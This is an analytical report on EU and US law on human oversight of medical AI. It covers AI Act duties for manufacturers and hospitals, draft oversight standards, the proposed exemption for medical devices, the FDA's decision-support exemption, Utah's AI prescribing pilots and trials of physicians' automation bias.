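Article 9 of the AI Act contains nearly the same list. It reserves mitigation and control measures for risks that the manufacturer cannot eliminate, which implies an order of priority without stating one. It also lets manufacturers combine the Act's risk management with the process they already run under device law, so the maker of the X-ray software can keep one risk file for both.

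One risk is that a radiologist accepts a wrong "normal" label. Training the model better or replacing "normal" with a less reassuring word would reduce this risk by design. A protective measure might automatically send any film that scored close to the threshold to a second reader. The lowest-ranked option is a sentence in the manual advising radiologists not to rely on the label.

That sentence ranks last because it works only if the radiologist reads it, remembers it months later, notices that the film on the screen is the kind it describes, and has time to act on it. Suppose nine in ten radiologists receive the warning, eight in ten of those remember it, and half of those who remember apply it to the relevant film. Radiologists would then apply the warning to 36% of the films where it matters. The screen would also still show the word "normal", which is the cause of the problem. The changed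 label, by contrast, appears on every film, including the last one of a night shift and those read by a locum who hasn't seen the manual.

Warnings are still necessary for risks that no design removes. It makes sense to rank them last because they are easy to add, and a manufacturer could otherwise meet most of its duty by lengthening the manual.

Human oversight measures fall at different points in this order. A hidden label is part of the design, while asking the hospital to train its radiologists is close to a warning. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, treats oversight as a risk control that the manufacturer has to implement and verify. That seems right, but it is demanding, because if the manufacturer's risk file assumes that radiologists catch nine out of ten of the software's misses, somebody should have measured that rate.

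Manufacturers usually design the human side of a device by following IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices. The manufacturer describes the intended users, where they work and how they use the device. It then identifies which mistakes they might make and which of those could cause harm, designs the interface with those situations in mind, tries out early versions, and evaluates the finished interface with representative users. The standard also ranks safe design first, protective measures second and information for safety third. Manufacturers have to evaluate that information too, so one that relies on a warning has to find out whether users notice and understand it.

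The standard defines a "use error" as an action, or a failure to act, that produces a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. A classic example is a nurse who types 50 instead of 5.0 into an infusion pump. A radiologist who signs an incorrect "normal" report may have operated the software correctly, but the definition seems to cover this case too, because neither the manufacturer nor the radiologist wanted a missed nodule. The manufacturer of the X-ray software would then have to consider situations such as a tired radiologist having ten seconds to sign the report on an X-ray with a nodule behind the heart.

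Whether a manufacturer designs a safeguard against a particular risk depends largely on its own list of hazards. If it never lists the risk that a radiologist will agree when the AI wrongly calls a scan normal, it is unlikely to design a safeguard against it. Schnitzer and colleagues classed all 18 requirements in Article 9 as process duties, not as requirements aimed at a specific AI risk. They conclude that the Act deliberately leaves manufacturers to identify the particular risks, and that the risks it does name are a minimum. All four raters worked at the same institution, and they agreed least on which requirements concern AI risks, so the exact count matters less than the general pattern.

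Article 9(3) also limits the risks covered to those that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce, so the manufacturer does not have to solve the hospital's staff shortage. It does have to foresee that radiologists are busy, because Article 9 requires it to consider the likely context of use and the training it can expect users to have.

### The draft European standard on oversight

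A harmonised standard could make all this much more concrete. The European standards bodies have drafted one, prEN 18229-3:2026. Its contents list appears in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from DIN, the German standards institute. The list gives only the subjects, not the requirements, but the subjects are well chosen.

The draft ties oversight to risk management. It has clauses on identifying risk scenarios, on the time available to react, and on systems where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The clause on reaction time would distinguish the X-ray software, which a person may be able to correct hours later, from an insulin pump that acts within seconds. Another clause covers "Overload and conflict". If it limits how many alerts or films one person handles, it would address something Article 14 never mentions.

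Measures come in three categories:

- retrospective review, such as the monthly re-reading of "normal" films;
- intervention when an alert triggers it, such as a warning that the share of "normal" results has jumped;
- continuous monitoring, such as a nurse who watches a patient's automated insulin doses on a ward.

Radiologists approve each output before it takes effect by signing the report. This kind of approval has no category heading of its own. It may fall under continuous monitoring, or under the separate clauses on disregarding and overriding an output. The final text should make clear where it belongs, because signing each report is the usual arrangement in medicine.

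The part on deployer-implemented measures is the most relevant to who designs which safeguards. Its clauses cover the conditions for using such measures and how to document them, and one is headed "Limitations on residual risk". A strict limit on residual risk would stop a manufacturer from selling software with a serious known weakness and leaving the hospital to catch the resulting errors, while a loose limit would add little to Article 14(3). Other clauses cover training material for overseers and functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving the system to a safe state.

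According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British version of the standard is primarily for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service, and it is not specific to any sector. The manufacturer of the X-ray software would still have to work out how the general clauses apply to films, nodules and reading times, and a hospital that only buys the software is not the main intended reader.

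The document is still a draft. DIN opened it for public comment in Germany in August 2026 and closed the enquiry on 7 October, but no result appears to have been published by early December. To speed up their AI standards, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure, to skip the formal vote when an enquiry is positive and hold the comments for the next version. If this route applies to Part 3, a flaw that a hospital spots in the draft might remain in the published standard until the next version. Even after publication, the standard gives a presumption of compliance only once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal.

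AESIA's guide and VDE's article are out of date in naming Part 1 of the series as the future oversight standard. Part 1 now covers only logging, as CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows.

### Why the manufacturer should do most of the design

The manufacturer is in a better position than any hospital to learn how the software fails. During development it can test the software on thousands of films with known answers and find that the misses cluster behind the heart or on films from portable machines. A hospital learns this slowly. If the software labels 1,000 films normal each month and is wrong about five of them, a hospital that re-reads a random 5% will find one error every four months on average. Two hundred such hospitals would together find about fifty a month, enough to reveal a pattern quickly if somebody, most obviously the manufacturer, collects the results.

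The manufacturer also controls the screen. A hospital cannot replace the word "normal" with a better one unless the product allows it, and altering the software to do so might make the hospital the legal manufacturer. When the manufacturer changes the word, the correction reaches all two hundred hospitals, whereas staff training would have to happen at each one and be repeated whenever someone new joined.

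But the manufacturer may design for a radiologist who reads in a quiet room with no phone and no queue, and few radiologists work in those conditions. It also has a commercial reason to do so, because it sells the software partly on the time it saves, and a safeguard that adds thirty seconds per film makes the product less attractive. It will be tempted to leave the slow safeguards to the hospital, so that its own figures don't include the time they take.

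The law partly settles this question. The manufacturer must consider the likely context of use, and under IEC 62366-1 it has to describe the real users and their working environment. A company that tests only rested experts in a quiet room has not done this properly. But even a company that designs for busy departments in general cannot design for the week when two of a particular hospital's four radiologists are ill.

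### Why some of it has to stay with the hospital

Hospital staff know about that week, and they know their patients. A hospital in an old mining region may see many lungs with scars that resemble nodules, so software trained on the general population could perform worse there than its instructions suggest. Staff also know which computer the family doctors' letters come from, and therefore whether an overridden label still appears in them. The hospital can also act quickly. The head of radiology can have every "normal" film read twice from the next day, while a software update may need weeks of work and perhaps a new assessment.

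The hospital probably bought the software because it was short of radiologists, so it has the most to gain from quick checking. If it designs the checks, it also decides how thorough they are. A small clinic with one doctor may have nobody who could design them, and patients would get different protection depending on where they had their X-ray.

However, hospitals do not have to start from nothing. With medicines, the company establishes the dose and lists the interactions, while the hospital decides who checks a prescription and when. Small clinics could share a team that re-reads films. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it accepts most of the case for having the manufacturer design the safeguards, because the hospital is then implementing a design that someone else has made and tested.

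The AI Act's division therefore looks broadly right, but it depends on the manufacturer being specific. If the manufacturer states in the instructions that the safeguard works at one minute per film, a hospital that can spare only fifteen seconds knows that it should not use the software at that pace. If the manufacturer asks only for "sufficient time", it can say that it required enough time and the hospital can say that it provided enough, even though the radiologist still has only fifteen seconds per film.

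### Being aware of automation bias is not the same as avoiding it

Automation bias fits this division badly. Article 14(4)(b) requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find nothing in its drafting history that explains why it names only this one. VDE's summary lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things oversight must ensure, a sensible aim that goes beyond what the paragraph requires.

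People who know about the bias can still have it, and a shorter list of films may reduce it without making anyone more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for requiring only awareness, when the aim is presumably to reduce the bias. They see a considerable risk that manufacturers will treat the duty as one of merely notifying users. For the X-ray software, that would mean a paragraph in the manual, which is the kind of safety measure that device law ranks last.

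Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading. Because Article 14(1) requires *effective* oversight, they say, a manufacturer should have to find out whether its measures work and, if awareness proves insufficient, adopt measures that reduce automation bias. This is persuasive as a reading of the Article's purpose, but the drafters wrote "remain aware" when they could have written "prevent", and a manufacturer facing a fine would surely point that out. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves say the weaker wording may reflect continuing scientific uncertainty about both the causes of the bias and its remedies.

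Their other complaint is about who bears the duty. The Act mentions automation bias only among the manufacturer's obligations, but the bias occurs in the hospital. Research links the bias to the interface's design and how it presents information, which the manufacturer controls. Research also links it to workload, training, accountability, task complexity, the social environment, and the user's tiredness and character. The manufacturer controls hardly any of these factors, several of which the hospital controls.

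Laux and Ruschemeier would close the gap through Article 26(2), which requires the hospital to assign people with the necessary competence, training and support. Because the Act singles out automation bias, they argue, the hospital should also have to make overseers aware of it, as far as it controls the causes. They call this reading possible and plausible, but not certain. It fits the X-ray case well, because the manufacturer would be responsible for the word "normal" and the hospital for the 120 films on the list, and neither could excuse itself by blaming the other.

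A duty to prevent automation bias could also lead to too many overrides. A manufacturer worried about compliance might design the software to express doubt about everything, so that radiologists overrule it more often. Some of those corrections would be wrong, and patients would have unnecessary scans that the hospital would pay for, while the manufacturer could report a high number of overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's exclusive concern with over-reliance may reflect a preference for human mistakes over mistakes that people adopt from a machine. That preference is hard to defend in medicine, because a missed nodule is equally dangerous to the patient whether the mistake began with the radiologist or the software.

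Enforcement would be difficult under either reading, because it is rarely possible to tell from one wrong decision that a bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect experts to examine the conditions of oversight instead, such as what the overseers had learned about the bias and how quickly they made their decisions. They add that it is often unclear what the unbiased decision would have been, as in hiring, where people disagree about what is fair. The correct answer is easier to establish in radiology, where a later scan often shows whether there was a nodule, although it may come months after the report.

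Since Parliament is unlikely to reopen Article 14 soon, Laux and Ruschemeier would put the remedy into the harmonised standards. A clause would require manufacturers, and ideally hospitals, to keep up with research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. The best safeguard might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, though they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose that cost on every high-risk system. A checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper. The draft standard has since gained clauses headed "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias", so its drafters may be willing to go further than Laux and Ruschemeier expected. But a standard written mainly for manufacturers would still do little about the hospital's list of 120 films.

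## How secure is the manufacturer's duty in Europe, and what does US law do instead?

EU law requires manufacturers to design human oversight into high-risk AI, but this duty does not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028 and may be removed for them before then. A proposal before the European Parliament would exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act, including Article 14, on what an overseer must be able to do, and Article 26, on the hospital's duties. US law has no general duty of this kind, and a program may not count as a medical device there if a clinician can check the reasons behind its advice.

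### Why the duty starts in August 2028

The high-risk duties for medical devices were due to start on 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council postponed them by a year in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law of July 2026, because the technical standards and the national authorities were both running late. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, Parliament and the Council both chose fixed dates instead. The duty to design oversight will therefore start in August 2028 even if the European standard on oversight is still a draft.

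A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date can go on selling the model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Suppose the X-ray software goes on sale in June 2028 and its design stays the same. A private clinic could buy it in 2031, and neither the manufacturer nor the clinic would have any high-risk duties for it under the Act.

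Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, whether or not their design changes. That deadline may cover software sold to public hospitals, though some public hospitals may not count as public authorities.

This exemption can discourage manufacturers from redesigning their software, because a significant redesign would bring in all the duties at once. A manufacturer that discovers its software misses nodules behind the heart might need such a redesign. Device law still requires it to deal with known safety problems, but it would have a reason to prefer a small fix or a warning. Most AI software changes often enough, however, that few products are likely to stay exempt for long.

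### The power to remove duplicate requirements

The July 2026 law also lets the Commission limit specific AI Act requirements for products such as medical devices where device law already covers those requirements. This power, in the new Article 2(13), applies to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The Commission must adopt the necessary rules, called delegated acts, by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties start. Parliament or the Council can block each act within three months, or six if either asks for an extension.

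Article 14 is within that range, so in principle the Commission could limit the manufacturer's duty to design oversight. It could do so only if the product's own law provides equivalent or higher protection on the same point and the limit does not reduce the AI Act's overall protection.

This looks easy for risk management, where the two laws are nearly the same, but it is much harder for Article 14, which has no counterpart in the MDR. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors, which overlaps with helping the radiologist interpret the output correctly, but it has no equivalent to the ability to override the output. MDCG also states that the device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. If the Commission applies its own conditions properly, Article 14 should remain largely intact.

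Article 26 is outside the range, so the Commission cannot use this power to relieve hospitals of their duties. Taylor Wessing advises manufacturers that they must satisfy both sets of rules until the Commission adopts a limit.

### The proposal to move devices to Section B

The larger threat to the duty comes from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2025) 1023), published in December 2025. It mainly aims to simplify the MDR and IVDR, but one short article would move both regulations from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act.

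The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, alongside each product's own law. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as aircraft. The exceptions are the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, a rule on testing in real-world conditions, and a group of articles that mostly amend other laws or deal with transition and review. The rules on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test programmes) would apply only once device law had taken over the AI requirements.

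The X-ray software would therefore still be "high-risk", but the label would have little effect. Article 14 would no longer require the manufacturer to let radiologists override the software, and Article 13 would no longer require it to explain the software's limitations to the hospital. Article 26 would no longer require the hospital to assign oversight to competent people with enough authority and support. Read literally, the change would even end the hospital's duty to support its staff's AI literacy, which already applies.

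Emergency triage software might be treated differently because it is also on the Annex III list of sensitive uses. The duties attached to that list do not depend on Section A, so they could continue to apply. However, under the Act "only" the few remaining articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and a manufacturer could argue that this excludes the Annex III duties too.

Other parts of the proposal would also reduce outside checks. Some software would move to a lower risk class. Any that fell to the lowest class would no longer need a notified body, and so would no longer be high-risk by this route. For many low- and medium-risk devices that still need one, the notified body would examine the technical file of one representative device from a group. If a company had five similar imaging products, the notified body might read the file for only one and miss a confusing label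 on another.

The Commission estimates that the whole package would save more than €3 billion a year, though most of the package is unrelated to AI. It did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were targeted and had no viable alternatives. That argument is hard to accept for the AI provision, since keeping devices in Section A was an obvious alternative, and Parliament and the Council chose it a few months later.

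### What "take into account" would leave

Under the proposal, the Commission could restore AI requirements through device law by using delegated acts to amend the MDR's general safety requirements, including to deal with new technologies. When it did so for high-risk AI, it would have to "take into account" the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 14.

The Commission can decide whether to adopt any AI rules for devices, because the proposal says it "may" use its powers "where needed". If it does, it can also decide how closely to follow Article 14. It might copy the whole article into the MDR, or require only that the instructions explain how to reject an output. Either would be compatible with having taken Article 14 into account.

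When Parliament and the Council moved machinery to Section B in July 2026, they required the Commission to write the corresponding AI requirements into machinery law. These must reflect the relevant high-risk requirements, provide consistent protection and apply by 2 August 2028. COM(2025) 1023 includes no such obligation or deadline for medical devices. AI in machinery could therefore end up with firmer rules on human oversight than AI in medical devices.

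The hospital's duties would be even less secure. They are in Article 26, outside the section of the Act that contains the AI requirements the Commission must take into account. The MDR's general safety requirements concern the device and its manufacturer, so they would be an odd place to regulate a hospital's staff rota. Even the machinery model would not solve this, because the list of provisions to carry over into machinery law also omits Article 26.

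National law would fill part of the gap. Germany's ordinance for operators of medical devices, for example, requires device users to have suitable training or experience. But these rules differ between countries and were not written to deal with a wrong "normal" label. A rule that someone must know how to operate the X-ray software is much narrower than a duty to give that person the authority and support to disagree with it.

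If the change took effect before August 2028, devices would leave Section A before the high-risk duties had ever applied to them. Nobody in hospitals would notice a difference that day, but patients would lose protection they had been due to receive.

### Double regulation, or the only rule on oversight?

Manufacturers reasonably object to following two laws for one product. The industry association MedTech Europe argues in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that the MDR and IVDR already set rigorous requirements, and that adding the AI Act creates complexity and paperwork without raising the standard of safety. It also warns that patients may wait longer for new technology. A small company that makes X-ray software may have only one or two people handling regulation. If they spend months describing the same risk in two formats, they have less time to find out which nodules the software misses.

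MedTech Europe wants a single route, in which a notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* says that safeguards such as human oversight would remain intact under a similar plan that Parliament supported earlier in 2026. Notified bodies would still need specific competence in AI under the Commission's proposal, according to *EU MDR and IVDR poised to remain main framework for medical AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

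But if the Commission never writes a rule on human oversight into device law, notified bodies will have none to apply, however much their staff know about AI. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) made this objection to the earlier plan, under which AI devices would have kept the high-risk label without meaningful duties. The safeguards would have depended on later rules, with no guarantee of when those rules would arrive or what they would cover.

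Six organisations went further in an open letter to the Commission in July 2026. BEUC's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026) points out that the AI Act already allows one set of technical documentation, one declaration of conformity and a combined quality system. Serious health incidents go through the existing device reporting system. The signatories accept that the two laws need coordination but want it done through guidance. According to MLex's *AI medical devices shouldn't be removed from EU AI law's scope* (2026), a news summary, the group includes consumer, healthcare, digital rights and standards organisations. BEUC also lists hospitals among those the signatories represent, even though Article 26 puts duties on hospitals. Hospitals may think the duties are worth accepting if manufacturers have to tell them how their products fail.

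The German Medical Association (2026) generally supports the plan to simplify device law and recognises the aim of regulating AI devices through their own sector's rules, but it objects that the MDR has no concept of a deployer. The MDR has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties for the hospital, which decides how much time the radiologist gets. Moving the manufacturer's requirements into the MDR would therefore not carry over the hospital's duties.

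The association would prefer to drop the move to Section B. Failing that, it wants the MDR itself to contain both the high-risk requirements and the hospital's duties, because it considers human oversight too important to leave to delegated acts. As a last resort, it would change "take into account" to "include" and mention human oversight and deployers explicitly. It also wants any change to wait until the replacement rules are in force, so that there is no gap between the two sets of rules.

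These fallback options seem to answer the industry's complaint better than either side's preferred outcome. They would give manufacturers one law and one assessment while keeping the substance of Articles 14 and 26. Duplication is a good reason to move a requirement to another law, but not to make it optional, and human oversight is one of the points where the two laws overlap least.

### After the committee vote

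Parliament's health committee voted on the Commission's proposal on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the result as largely keeping the proposal. The move to Section B therefore probably survived in some form. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection bodies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

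Some of the association's members are notified bodies that earn fees from assessing devices, so they have a commercial interest in this. Their warning is still worth taking seriously, because they see the technical files that manufacturers submit, and a less thorough assessment would leave fewer people outside the company who know how the product works.

The full Parliament had not voted by 5 December. The Spanish medical news site Redacción Médica reported in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) that the vote would take place later that month. A vote in favour would not change the law by itself, since the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must also agree to the text.

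The Council may be harder to persuade than Parliament. During the negotiations on Regulation 2026/1744, Parliament wanted to move all the product laws in Section A to Section B, but the Council's position kept medical devices in Section A, according to MedTech Europe. Parliament was not united, though. By July its committee on the internal market and consumer protection had a draft opinion that rejected the move, according to BEUC. The Council might now accept the move for devices, as it did for machinery, perhaps with a similar obligation on the Commission to write replacement rules.

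For now, the manufacturer of the X-ray software has to plan for Article 14 to apply in August 2028. Most of that work would be useful whether or not the Commission's proposal passes, because device law will still require the manufacturer to study how radiologists use the software and to reduce use errors. A hospital has less certainty, because if the proposal passes unchanged, no EU law will require the hospital to give its radiologists the time and authority to overrule the software.

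### The US exemption for advice a clinician can check

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and a product must meet all four of its conditions:

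- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a device that records signals, such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a healthcare professional, or gives that professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
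- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition, the one concerning human oversight, depends on what the product makes possible and how its developer intends people to use it. It does not depend on how often clinicians actually review the basis for its recommendations, or whether they notice a wrong one when they do.

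The FDA explains how it applies the test in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. To meet the fourth condition, the developer should describe in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in validation. The clinician should also be able to see relevant facts about the patient, including which data are missing. The guidance is not binding, but a developer that ignores it risks a dispute with the agency.

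Urgency can rule out the exemption, because a doctor who must act within minutes may not have time to review anything. In the 2022 version of the guidance, the FDA linked this to automation bias, which it expected to increase when people have too little time to consider other information. But a doctor may be just as rushed when the decision is not urgent, for instance because thirty other patients are waiting, and the developer's description of the product may not reveal that.

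The 2026 revision widened the exemption in practice. Previously, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. This removes an artificial requirement, since a developer could satisfy the old rule by adding two poor options to one good one. But a single answer may be easier to accept without thinking, and clinicians now have to notice for themselves if a second option was reasonable.

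### One exempt product and one regulated product

A hypothetical program helps hospital doctors choose an antibiotic for pneumonia. It takes the patient's age, allergies and kidney results from the record, compares them with a published guideline, and suggests a drug and dose. Next to the suggestion, it displays the relevant guideline passage and notes that it lowered the dose because of the kidney results and that those results are two weeks old.

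This program would probably be exempt because it analyses no image or signal, uses ordinary medical information, and advises a doctor who can check its reasoning against the guideline. The developer would not need the FDA's permission to sell it. The developer also would not have to test whether tired doctors notice that the kidney results are old, although this would be the most useful thing to know about the design.

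The answer is less clear if the developer replaces the guideline with a machine-learning model trained on a million hospital admissions. The screen could describe the training data and report that the model agreed with specialists 92% of the time. This would help a doctor decide whether to trust the model in general, but not explain why it recommended this drug for this patient. A strict reading of "the basis for such recommendations" would require that explanation, and many current models cannot provide a reliable one. If the FDA accepts a general description instead, the fourth condition will protect patients much less.

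The chest X-ray software is much easier to classify. It analyses a medical image, so it fails the first condition and is a device, even though the radiologist can review every part of the original film on the same screen. The antibiotic program would also lose its exemption if the developer added a feature analysing the continuous signal from a bedside monitor to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

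Congress therefore treated the possibility of review as insufficient for images and signals. The distinction is defensible because clinicians can often check a text recommendation against a source, while a subtle nodule may be hard to see even for someone looking for it. But it is also crude, since a plausible paragraph of medical advice can be hard to check too, especially if the doctor would have to read twenty pages of notes to discover an omission.

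### What the FDA expects on human factors

If a product is a regulated device, the FDA may expect evidence that people can use it safely. Its main guidance on this is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). Human factors is the study of how people interact with a product. The process in the guidance is similar to the one in IEC 62366-1, the usability standard that European manufacturers follow.

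The guidance focuses on critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if a user performed them wrongly or not at all. In the final validation test, representative users work with the finished design under realistic conditions. Testers watch for mistakes and near misses, then ask the participants why they happened.

The FDA recommends testing with at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. This is enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If a design flaw affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of 15 participants encounters it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. If it affects one in twenty, the chance falls to about 54%. A test of this size can show that the screen is confusing, but it is too small to estimate precisely how often radiologists will accept a wrong label.

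As with a European manufacturer's list of hazards, what the test covers depends on which tasks the manufacturer considers critical. For the X-ray software, it might list opening the right patient's film and reading the label correctly. Radiologists could perform both tasks perfectly and still sign a wrong report. The test would address oversight only if the manufacturer also listed "recognise that the label is wrong" and included some wrongly labelled films. The FDA's definition of a critical task is broad enough to include this one, because failing to recognise the error could cause serious harm.

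For some imaging software, US rules come closer to testing the person and the product together. The FDA's classification for medical image analysers, which covers software that points out possible abnormalities to a radiologist, calls for testing whether the device will "improve reader performance as intended". Depending on the product, this may involve a study in which radiologists read images with and without the software. In 2021, the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the UK also published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, including one that calls for a focus on how the human and the AI perform as a team. The principles are not binding, but they address whether oversight works in practice more directly than a list of controls the radiologist must have.

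The FDA mainly regulates manufacturers and products, and generally leaves the practice of medicine to the states. US federal law has no close equivalent of Article 26, which requires hospitals to give their overseers enough support. A US manufacturer can recommend a minimum reading time for each film, but the FDA has little control over hospital staffing.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has begun testing a different arrangement, in which doctors become less involved as the AI treats more patients. In October 2026, the state started a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, *Becker's Hospital Review*, 2026).

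The state set the pilot's three stages of physician review in advance. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

These samples are small for a decision about safety. If the physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. After 500 without an error, the limit would be about 0.6%. That might be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes cause irritation or leave the acne untreated, but it would be far too high for drugs such as insulin or blood thinners. These figures also assume that the reviewing physicians catch every error, but the physicians may see only the information that the AI collected. If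 a patient did not mention that she was pregnant, the AI might prescribe a cream that doctors avoid in pregnancy, and the reviewer might approve it without knowing about the pregnancy either.

In an earlier pilot in Utah, the company Doctronic's AI makes a simpler decision about a wider range of medicines. It can renew existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions. When the pilot began in January 2026, Politico reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Counting by class is sensible, because an AI that performs well with blood pressure tablets may not perform well with antidepressants.

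Neither product fits the federal exemption well, because it covers software that advises a healthcare professional and these systems act for patients directly. Utah can relax its own rules on who may prescribe, but it cannot change the federal definition of a device. The pilots may therefore raise questions for the FDA that Utah's approval does not settle.

### A duty in Europe, a way out in the US

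In the US, a program may fall outside device regulation if a clinician can check its advice. But under the EU's AI Act, a clinician's involvement does not change the product's class, and the manufacturer of a high-risk product must make that involvement effective.

The difference matters most for products such as the machine-learning version of the antibiotic program. In Europe, software that provides information for treatment decisions generally needs review by a notified body under the MDR. This version would therefore usually be high-risk, and its manufacturer would have to design oversight measures from August 2028. In the US, the same program could reach hospitals without any outside review if its explanation met the fourth condition. The difference is much smaller for the X-ray software, which is a regulated device in both places, and regulators in both expect the manufacturer to study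 how people use it.

The US approach has the advantage of rewarding developers for showing their reasoning, because a clear explanation can spare them device regulation. In Europe, providing the same explanation does not change a manufacturer's class or duties. The US approach also gets simple, useful tools to doctors sooner, and a doctor with a good antibiotic program may make fewer mistakes than one without.

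The exemption's weakness is that it assumes clinicians who can check the basis of advice will do so. A developer can meet the fourth condition with a link to the full reasoning, even if clinicians open it for only one patient in fifty. The exemption is a sensible way to avoid unnecessary regulation if clinicians usually check, but if they usually don't, it removes outside review from products that nobody is effectively checking.

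The European approach is better in principle because it makes someone responsible for whether the check works. But as of December 2026, that responsibility does not yet bind medical device makers. Until August 2028, radiologists in Munich and Boston depend on much the same protections, namely what the manufacturer learned from its usability tests and how much time the hospital allows for each film.

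## How often do clinicians accept wrong advice from AI?

The European and US rules both rely on clinicians noticing when software is wrong. Researchers mostly study how often clinicians notice by deliberately placing wrong outputs, called seeded errors, in a test. As with the missed nodule, the hardest thing to establish is what the clinician would have decided without the software, and some of the best-known experiments did not measure it.

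### Trained physicians and a chatbot's errors

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, which are AI systems that generate text. Part of the course covered how to evaluate a model's answers. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

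The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22. One group received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. The other received recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. The trial's public registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

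Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These scores measure diagnostic reasoning, not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. According to a second registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for or against each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps. On the top diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

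The preprint's 95% confidence interval for the 14-point gap was 8.3 to 19.7 points, but the published version gives a different interval. The preprint's interval is also about as narrow as it would be if all 264 case scores were independent, although each of the 44 physicians contributed six. A doctor who trusts ChatGPT on one case will probably trust it on the next, so these scores provide less information than 264 independent ones would.

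The errors probably lowered scores by more than 14 points in the cases where they occurred. The two groups received equally sound advice on three of the six cases. If they did equally well on those, the raw difference of 11.6 points across all six would mean a difference of about 23 points on the three with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have seen the errors.

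The gap in scores does not show how often physicians accepted wrong advice, because a physician could lose points either by adopting the wrong diagnosis or by keeping the right one and giving weaker evidence for it. The trial also cannot show whether the training helped, because all 44 physicians had taken the course. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional measure on 72 AI-trained physicians.

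In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but biased answers from the model greatly reduced the benefit.

### Wrong AI advice, or just wrong advice?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that the drop reflects the effect of wrong information in general. A misleading referral letter from another doctor would probably lower the scores too. The trial cannot rule this out, because both groups used ChatGPT and nobody received the same errors from another source.

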